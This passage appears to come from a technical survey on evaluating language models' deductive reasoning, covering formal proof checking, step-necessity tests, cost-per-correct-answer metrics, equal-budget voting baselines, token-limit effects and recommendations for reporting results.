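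Translation is MATP's weak point. MATP failed to evaluate about 1% of responses on ProofWriter and on a version of PrOntoQA, but 32% on FOLIO, where people wrote the problems in natural prose. The system retries the translation when its verdict on the conclusion disagrees with the known label. This catches some bad translations, but it requires knowing the right answer and can miss an error that affects a single step.

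A proof accepted by MATP may still have gaps. The prover tests each step against all the premises, so a step that skips five inferences passes. Going by the published procedure, even a response that only states the correct conclusion would count as containing a proof. ReEfBench has a similar weakness.

These definitions explain much of the disagreement over DeepSeek-R1. FineLogic requires each step to follow from the statements it cites, while MATP accepts any step that follows from the premises. The figure of more than 96% also comes from problems that need only four inferences.

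### Proofs that a program can check directly

When a model writes its proof in a formal language, no translation is needed. If that language were Lean, a model's score would depend partly on how much Lean it saw in training, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou instead use NDL, a small language for propositional logic whose full description fits in a short prompt. A typical line is `C BY mp on (~A ==> C), (~A);`, which derives C by modus ponens from "if not A, then C" and "not A".

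A formal proof exposes gaps that a fluent explanation hides. In one problem the goal was "A and C", which follows from the premises. GPT-5 planned to get A from the premise "not C, or A" by considering both cases. The second case gives A immediately. In the first, GPT-5 asserted A, and the checker reported that nothing had established it. A test that scored only the label would have given full credit for the answer "true".

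Strict checking has the opposite problem of rejecting sound reasoning over slips in notation. In NDL, "p and q and r" means "p and (q and r)", so the left part is p. Gemini 2.5 Pro took "p and q" as the left part in a proof whose strategy was otherwise right, and the strict checker rejected the proof.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore also built a lenient checker. It repairs missing brackets and semicolons, ignores double negations and the order of the parts of an "and" statement, and accepts a proof that uses the rule for extracting the left part of an "and" statement to extract the right part. It stops at the first step whose conclusion doesn't follow or whose rule can't apply, and reports that step as the first real error.

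The study tested 24 models. The table covers 400 simple problems, most with three basic statements or fewer, and 200 harder ones about circuits. In the circuit problems, the model is told how each component should behave and given an output that is wrong, and it has to prove that at least one component is faulty.

| Model | Simple, strict | Simple, lenient | Circuits, strict | Circuits, lenient |
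|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 44% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 97% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 3% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

On the simple problems, the lenient checker raised scores by 19 points on average. On the circuits, GPT-5.1 went from almost always failing to usually succeeding under it. The lenient scores are a better measure of logical reasoning, but they are still imperfect because the checker rejects some harmless shortcuts, such as ending one case in a contradiction without then drawing the required conclusion from it.

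Slips also don't occur independently on each line, contrary to the simple model of a constant risk per step. On the circuit problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 5.7 repairable slips per 100 lines. If they were independent, a 30-line proof would have a 17% chance of containing none, and its proofs were generally longer. Yet 44% of them passed the strict checker. The slips must be concentrated in some of the proofs, perhaps because a model that misreads a rule misapplies it repeatedly.

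### The length of successful and failed proofs

For the simple problems, the shortest correct proof that any model found had a median length of 19 lines, and 36 lines were enough for 90% of the problems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also compared the ten strongest models on the problems that all ten had solved. The models' proofs were about equally long, with clear differences only in the longest tenth.

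Without this control, comparing the average length of each model's correct proofs could make a stronger model look wordy, because it solves harder problems, which may need longer proofs.

On the circuit problems, where proofs were about ten times as long, failed attempts were often longer than correct ones. On average, a model's median proof was about 1.5 times as long as its median correct proof. The ratio was above 2 for Grok 3, Llama 3.1 405B and o3-mini. Mistral's Magistral and Llama tended to keep writing when they had no solution.

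These ratios don't hold the problem fixed, so part of the gap may come from harder problems. A ratio near 1 also doesn't always indicate good judgment. GPT-5.2 and o4-mini both had ratios near 1, but GPT-5.2 had high accuracy while o4-mini solved only 2% of the problems. When o4-mini couldn't finish a proof, it often wrote a short outline and left out the details. Of its 200 proofs, 65 contained words such as "skip" or "omit".

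Length also explains little about which problems are hard. In another set of ProofGrid problems, the easier families often have the larger problems. The best model solved 72% of these problems overall, but no model reached 40% on problems about how many members a set can have, which require tracking many possible combinations at once. Developers have released stronger models since these tests.

One problem in that set shows that a proof can be valid and still contain unnecessary steps. Vampire proved its goal by contradiction, although a direct proof takes eight steps. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 all found exactly that direct proof. GPT-5.1 also proved the goal, but with a much longer argument.

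### Inferences that models reject on their own

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an invalid inference in a proof but reject the same inference when given it alone. They call this epistemic instability and measure it with an index that compares a model's proofs with its separate judgments about what follows from what. Even the strongest models had high instability, including on tasks where their accuracy was high.

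In such cases the model can recognize the error, so the error must come from writing the whole proof. The model may assert a statement because it needs it to finish, as GPT-5 did with A, or it may lose track of which assumptions still hold. A separate call that checks one inference at a time could catch some of these errors. Cumulative Reasoning's verifier does this, and removing it lowered the method's accuracy.

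The finding also helps explain why a language model can be good at checking single steps but unreliable at writing long proofs. The model can still misjudge a step, since some errors will look as plausible as valid steps in isolation.

### Deleting steps to find out whether they matter

Checking that a step is valid doesn't show whether the model needed it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-for-Accuracy*, tested whether steps were needed by removing them from a chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changed. They define the sensitivity of step t, ρ(t), as the rate at which deleting it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Their measure of effective logical depth is the sum of all the steps' sensitivities, multiplied by a scaling constant.

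With the constant set to 1, a ten-step response has an effective depth of 1.5 if three of its steps each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other seven have a sensitivity of 0. A hundred-step response with the same total sensitivity would have the same effective depth.

The main task is to add a list of 4 to 32 small integers one at a time, with a running total at each step. For lists of 32, Llama 3.1 8B got 1.2% right when it answered immediately and 57.6% when it wrote out every total. The researchers then showed the model only the first few totals from responses that had been correct and didn't let it write any more steps. Given four correct totals, it got none of the lists of 32 right.

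In a second experiment, the model could continue reasoning after a step was removed. On 32-number sums, Llama gave a wrong answer 53% of the time when an early step was removed, compared with 12% for a late step. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a few early steps are critical. However, their procedure hides the chosen step and everything after it, so removing an early step also leaves the model with far more adding to redo. The difference may therefore reflect the amount of remaining work rather than the importance of the early steps.

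The third experiment used solutions that people had written for grade-school word problems, and deleted the first one, two or three steps. The effect depended on what the model had to do with the rest:

- **Reading off the answer.** Without the question, the model had to find the answer in the remaining solution. Accuracy stayed at 97.6% or higher. This is partly by design, because the researchers excluded cases where the model's answer didn't appear in the remaining text.
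- **Solving the problem again.** With the question and the shortened solution, accuracy fell from 100% to between 76% and 80% after three deletions. The starting figure is 100% because the researchers kept only problems that the model had solved with the full text.

The same early step can therefore matter for one use but not for another. Deleting a step also changes the text in ways that may disrupt a model for other reasons, although control experiments indicated that format changes alone couldn't explain the losses.

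All three experiments use arithmetic. In deductive tests, deleting a step would show whether the model relies on having it written down, which is different from whether the step is mandatory. "Ines is a tea drinker" is mandatory in the original Ines problem if modus ponens is the only rule. But a capable model could still conclude that she is a chess player after that line is deleted, because it can infer the missing link from the premises without writing it. The deletion test would then class a mandatory step as redundant. Conversely, a model may rely on a step that another proof could avoid, because all its later steps build on it.

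### Steps that help without being part of the proof

Some steps may help a model find a proof that doesn't include them. In the Ines problem, for example, trying the cycling rule and dropping it may lead the model to the right rule, even though the finished proof doesn't use the cycling rule.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a technical reason why writing matters. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, unless it writes intermediate text and reads it back. A written line could therefore be useful because it makes more sequential calculation possible, even when no later step uses its literal content as a premise.

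The FineLogic results are consistent with this. Only 33.8% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions consisted entirely of relevant steps, compared with 56.2% of GPT-4o's, yet DeepSeek-R1 got 77.3% of FLD problems right and GPT-4o got 58.3%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the irrelevant steps may not have caused the higher accuracy, but they evidently didn't prevent it.

Extra text does not always help. In Feng and colleagues' mathematics experiment, deleting a failed branch from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning more than doubled the share of continuations that reached the right answer. On ReEfBench, the shallow models with long responses found hardly any additional conclusions. An unused step seems to help when it rules something out or points toward the next inference.

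When a problem's answer is "unknown", there is no proof, so its steps can't be sorted into those that belong to the proof and those that don't. Suppose the question is whether Ines is a swimmer, and a solver derives "Ines is a cyclist", which leads to nothing further. FineLogic's definition would class this step as irrelevant, but a solver that skipped it would not have ruled out that some rule makes every cyclist a swimmer.

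## How should accuracy and reasoning cost be compared?

The fairest way to compare two methods is to give them the same reasoning budget and see which solves more problems. When their budgets differ, the most useful figure is the extra reasoning cost per additional correct answer. The more common figure, total cost divided by the number of correct answers, can favour a method that solves very few problems.

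### Cost per correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the expected cost of one correct answer to a problem as C/R, where C is the expected cost of an attempt and R is the probability that the attempt is right. A model that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, so a correct answer costs four times as much as an attempt. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. The definition assumes that attempts are independent, and it is useful in practice only if someone can recognize the right answer.

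The number of steps per right answer also applies to one problem at a time, while papers usually publish averages over a test set. Suppose a method spends five steps on each of two problems, always solving the first and never the second. It averages ten steps per right answer, but the true figures are five for the first problem and infinity for the second.

When computed from averages, the ratio favors guessing with few tokens. On a test with equal numbers of true and false answers, a program that always prints "true" uses two tokens per right answer, fewer than any method that reasons.

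### The cost of each further correct answer

The average proof accuracies and step counts that He and Roy published for GPT-4o show the difference between the two figures:

| Method | Proofs right | Steps per problem | Steps per correct proof | Extra steps per additional correct proof, against chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.0% | 4.4 | 6.1 | – |
| Tree of Thoughts | 83.1% | 15.7 | 18.9 | 102 |
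| LogicTree | 95.6% | 20.3 | 21.2 | 67 |
| Selection-Inference | 70.4% | 17.0 | 24.1 | fewer right |
| LAMBADA | 81.6% | 21.5 | 26.3 | 178 |
| Cumulative Reasoning | 75.5% | 24.6 | 32.6 | 577 |

Chain of thought takes by far the fewest steps per correct proof, but it fails on more than a quarter of the problems. The last column shows how many more steps than chain of thought the other methods take for each additional correct proof. On 100 problems, LogicTree takes 1,590 more steps and gets 23.6 more right, or about 67 steps for each additional proof. Tree of Thoughts takes 1,130 more steps and gets 11.1 more right, or about 102 steps for each.

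LogicTree is therefore the better choice for someone who would accept more than 67 extra steps per additional correct proof, and chain of thought is better for someone who would accept only fewer. Tree of Thoughts is never the best choice, because it takes 102 extra steps per additional proof compared with chain of thought. Anyone who accepts that would do better to go on to LogicTree, which takes only 37 more steps for each further proof.

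The gap between LogicTree's 67 steps per additional proof and Tree of Thoughts' 102 isn't due to chance. With 1,790 problems, and treating the step averages as exact, the plausible ranges are roughly 61 to 75 for LogicTree and 82 to 135 for Tree of Thoughts. The choice of test set matters more. LogicTree takes 22 steps per additional proof on ParaRules, a version of ProofWriter that people reworded, and about 178 on PrOntoQA-OOD, where chain of thought already got 83% right. On RobustLR, which tests whether a model can handle logical variations of a problem, both tree methods take about 39.

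### The accuracy-cost frontier

A method is on the accuracy-cost frontier if no alternative equals or beats it on both accuracy and reasoning cost. Selection-Inference is off the frontier because chain of thought is more accurate and has a lower reasoning cost. LAMBADA and Cumulative Reasoning are off it because LogicTree beats them on both measures. Tree of Thoughts seems to be on it, since LogicTree has a higher reasoning cost and chain of thought is less accurate.

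A user can combine methods. If a program sends a random 71% of problems to LogicTree and the other 29% to chain of thought, it averages 15.7 steps, the same as Tree of Thoughts. Its expected accuracy is 88.8%, compared with 83.1% for Tree of Thoughts. It can match Tree of Thoughts' accuracy by sending only 47% of problems to LogicTree, which lowers the average to 11.9 steps. The program doesn't have to identify which problems are hard, but one that could would do better still.

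### Steps, tokens and seconds

This ranking depends on He and Roy's counting rules. Counting calls instead, with a whole chain of thought as one call, raises the number needed for an additional proof to 82 for LogicTree and 132 for Tree of Thoughts, but their order stays the same.

Counting tokens instead of steps could reverse the order. Tree of Thoughts achieves 47% of LogicTree's gain in accuracy over chain of thought, so it belongs on the frontier only if it uses less than 47% of LogicTree's extra steps or tokens. It uses 71% of the extra steps. But if, hypothetically, a chain of thought took 150 tokens, a Tree of Thoughts call 30 and a LogicTree call 60, Tree of Thoughts would use 471 tokens per problem and LogicTree 1,218. Each additional proof would then take about 2,900 extra tokens with Tree of Thoughts and 4,500 with LogicTree.

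The real difference could go either way, since a Tree of Thoughts call that derives several statements may run longer than a LogicTree call.

The same calculation can be done for ReEfBench, which reports token counts as well as accuracy. On its hardest problems, Claude Opus 4.5 used about 6,800 more tokens per additional right answer with thinking turned on, though its token counts may be too low. On the same problems, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B used about 64,000 more tokens per additional right answer than the Instruct version.

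Time is a third unit. Sun and colleagues timed three methods on the same device:

| Method | Steps per problem | Seconds per step | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | 18.40 | 7.77 | 142.93 |
| Cumulative Reasoning | 14.51 | 6.86 | 99.69 |
| DetermLR | 7.69 | 8.05 | 61.98 |

DetermLR took 47% fewer steps than Cumulative Reasoning but only 38% less time, because each of its steps took 17% longer. Running time also doesn't always reflect price. Sixteen separate chains of thought can run at once and take about as long as the slowest one, but the user pays for all sixteen. DetermLR must run its rounds one after another because each builds on earlier results.

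### Comparing methods at an equal budget

A method that makes many calls might beat a single chain of thought only because it generates more text. To test this, a researcher can use the same budget to generate independent chains of thought and take the majority answer, which is the self-consistency method mentioned earlier.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) allowed each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. It compared the vote with other methods, including Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its failed attempts and tries again, and a debate among six copies of a model. The vote regularly did better than the others on every dataset except HotpotQA, where it did equally well.

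Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with error estimates and more closely matched token counts. The study collected 16 chains per question and used subsets of them to work out how accurate a vote is at each token count. It then compared every method with a vote that used the same number of tokens, including the tokens the method used for critiques and checks. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the questions came from two mathematics tests.

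In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than the vote and ten were reliably worse. For example, the 7B model got 66.7% of competition problems right with one chain of 543 tokens. Self-Refine, which has the model criticize and rewrite its answer, used 2,627 tokens and also got 66.7%. A vote with the same number of tokens as Self-Refine got 73.0%.

Voting over more chains also has diminishing returns. On these problems, voting raised accuracy from 67.9% with one chain to 73.0%, using about 41,000 tokens per additional right answer. Continuing to 16 chains raised accuracy only to 74.4%, using roughly 400,000 tokens per additional right answer.

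In a second experiment, the model wrote eight answers and picked the best one, and Mirzaei compared its pick with the most common of the same eight. The most common answer was more accurate by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models, but by only 1 to 2 points for the 7B model, a gap that could be chance. Larger models may therefore judge their own answers well enough to make such methods worthwhile. Picking looked worse when the text the model read was counted along with the text it wrote, because the model has to reread all eight solutions. This measure would also add to LogicTree's total, since each of its calls includes worked examples.

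These are small models doing mathematics, and the evidence on deduction is more favourable to elaborate methods. Sun and colleagues compared such methods with a vote among 16 chains. With GPT-4, the vote scored 0.5 to 2.4 points higher than a single chain across their five test sets, and DetermLR scored 5 to 14 points higher than the vote. The other methods that make many calls were only 1.0 to 2.7 points ahead of the vote on ProofWriter. Without token counts, we can't tell whether the vote used more or fewer tokens than the other methods.

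He and Roy did not test a vote among several chains of thought. LogicTree's 20.3 steps are about as many as four or five chains would use, so comparing it with a vote among that many would show how much of its advantage comes from the search. Because a vote selects a label and not a proof, the researcher would also have to choose one of the chains that reached the winning label in order to score a proof.

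Voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes nearly every time. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered one of the deepest provable ProLong questions sixteen times, most or all of its answers would be "unprovable".

Some equal-budget studies count a problem as solved if any of k answers is right, a measure called pass@k. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare reasoning models with their non-reasoning versions on four kinds of puzzle. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on hard ones at every budget. Pass@k suits puzzles whose solutions a program can check, but it is useless on a true-or-false test because a model that gives both answers always passes.

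### Runs that reach the limit

Tests commonly count a run that reaches its step limit as wrong, which makes an unfinished proof look like a failure of reasoning.

Suppose a model finishes 70 of 100 problems, gets 63 of those right, and runs out of tokens on the other 30. Counting the unfinished runs as wrong gives an accuracy of 63%, and leaving them out gives 90%. With no token limit, the model might have scored from 63% to 93%. The 90% is probably too high an estimate of that score, because the unfinished problems are likely to be harder.

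A limit can also raise a score, because LogicTree's answer of "unknown" at the limit is sometimes the correct label.

Rathva (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, separated unfinished runs from other errors by recording why each run stopped. Three open reasoning models attempted 15 competition mathematics problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Of the 12 runs that ended naturally, 11 were right, while overall accuracy was about a quarter. Rathva attributes 8 of 11 errors to the token limit. The study is very small, and its counts don't quite agree, since Rathva also describes a problem on which all three models finished with the same wrong answer.

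A researcher can't assume that an unfinished run would have succeeded with more tokens. For example, QwQ-32B ran out of tokens on a problem whose answer is 797. With twice the limit, it settled on 34, checked that answer, correctly found it wrong, and submitted it anyway.

A tight token limit can make a model less accurate than it would be with no reasoning at all. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens four models normally used on mathematics problems, then limited them to between 10% and 70% of that number. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% right with half its usual tokens and 53% without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash got 17% with a tenth of its usual tokens and 67% without reasoning. Grok 4.1 was far less sensitive to the limit, scoring 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens.

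The researchers suggest that an incomplete chain of thought misleads a model. That may be true, but a run that stops before it writes an answer also scores zero, and they don't report how many runs stopped that early. Either way, the models' ranking depends on the length limit, so a test with a tight limit partly measures how briefly a model can write.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

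The best-known argument about limits concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Shojaee and colleagues, at Apple, asked reasoning models to write out every move, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight to ten disks. They interpreted this as a fundamental limitation of the models.

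In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test measured output length. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models almost always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that the Apple team had marked models wrong on unsolvable cases of another puzzle, River Crossing.

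The objection about River Crossing was correct, and the Apple team dropped those cases along with the towers of more than 12 disks. But the token limit can't explain why models failed at eight disks, where listing all 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen argues that models deliberately stop early. The illegal moves in their answers are evidence against this, because a list cut short on purpose should still contain only legal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten.

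Later experiments also suggest that token limits were only part of the problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, and it still struggled from about eight disks. The same model handled solvable River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs of travellers. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no Hanoi run reached a limit of 30,000 tokens.

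Even when the limit doesn't cause a failure, the model may still understand the puzzle. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that accuracy on Hanoi moves fell as it would if small random errors added up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) dealt with such errors by giving each move to a separate call and voting on it, and completed a Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. That took over a million calls, whereas a model can write a short program that solves the puzzle in a few thousand tokens. The number of tokens needed for a correct answer therefore also depends on the form of answer the test requires, such as a list of moves or a program.

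### The shortest of several runs

Average length hides how much a model's responses vary. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtFold*, introduced a measure called ML@k, the expected length of the shortest of k responses to the same problem. To estimate it, a researcher collects n responses, sorts their lengths from l₁ (the shortest) to lₙ, and averages the minimum over every possible group of k:

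ML@k = Σ lᵢ × C(n−i, k−1) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the sum runs from i = 1 to n − k + 1. Suppose four responses have 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 9,000 tokens. ML@1 is their average, 4,000. Three of the six possible pairs have a minimum of 1,000, two have a minimum of 2,000 and one has a minimum of 4,000, so ML@2 is 11,000/6, or about 1,830. ML@4 is the minimum of all four, 1,000.

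Liu and colleagues train models to skip reasoning steps they don't need. On competition mathematics, their model's responses were about as long on average as those of a model trained with a simple reward for brevity, but its ML@k fell faster as k grew. This means their model could sometimes finish problems, and perhaps solve them, in far fewer tokens than its average.

The formula includes every response, right or wrong. If the 1,000-token response above is a bad guess, it still sets the minimum, so a model that stops reasoning early can look efficient. ML@k is closer to a waiting time than a price. It suits a user who runs k copies at once and accepts the first to finish, but that user also pays for at least part of the other responses.

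Liu and colleagues also publish accuracy beside average tokens, which is easier to interpret. Their training raised the average accuracy of a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 64.6% to 67.4% across five mathematics and science tests, and shortened its responses from 10,234 to 4,496 tokens. That is an improvement regardless of how tokens are weighed against accuracy. Training a related 14B model with a length penalty instead saved 2,428 tokens per problem but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, or about 74,000 tokens saved for each right answer lost. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much a right answer is worth.

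### What a report should state

A reader needs five things to repeat these calculations and to judge whether a difference is real:

- The unit of cost, with the counting rule for every method. Tokens are the best common unit, provided the report separates what the model reads from what it writes and includes hidden reasoning.
- The limit on calls, steps or tokens, and how the scoring treats a run that reaches it, whether as wrong, as "unknown" or as missing.
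- The number of unfinished runs for each method and difficulty level, with accuracy both including and excluding them.
- The spread of accuracy and cost, across problems and across repeated runs. Mirzaei estimates that 150 questions can reliably detect only differences of about five or six points. On ReEfBench, Claude Opus 4.5 was one point more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used 1,600 more tokens, which works out at 160,000 tokens per additional right answer. With at most 100 problems, that one point could be chance, and the price with it.
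- A baseline at the same cost, normally a majority vote among sampled chains of thought, using the same model and the same limit.
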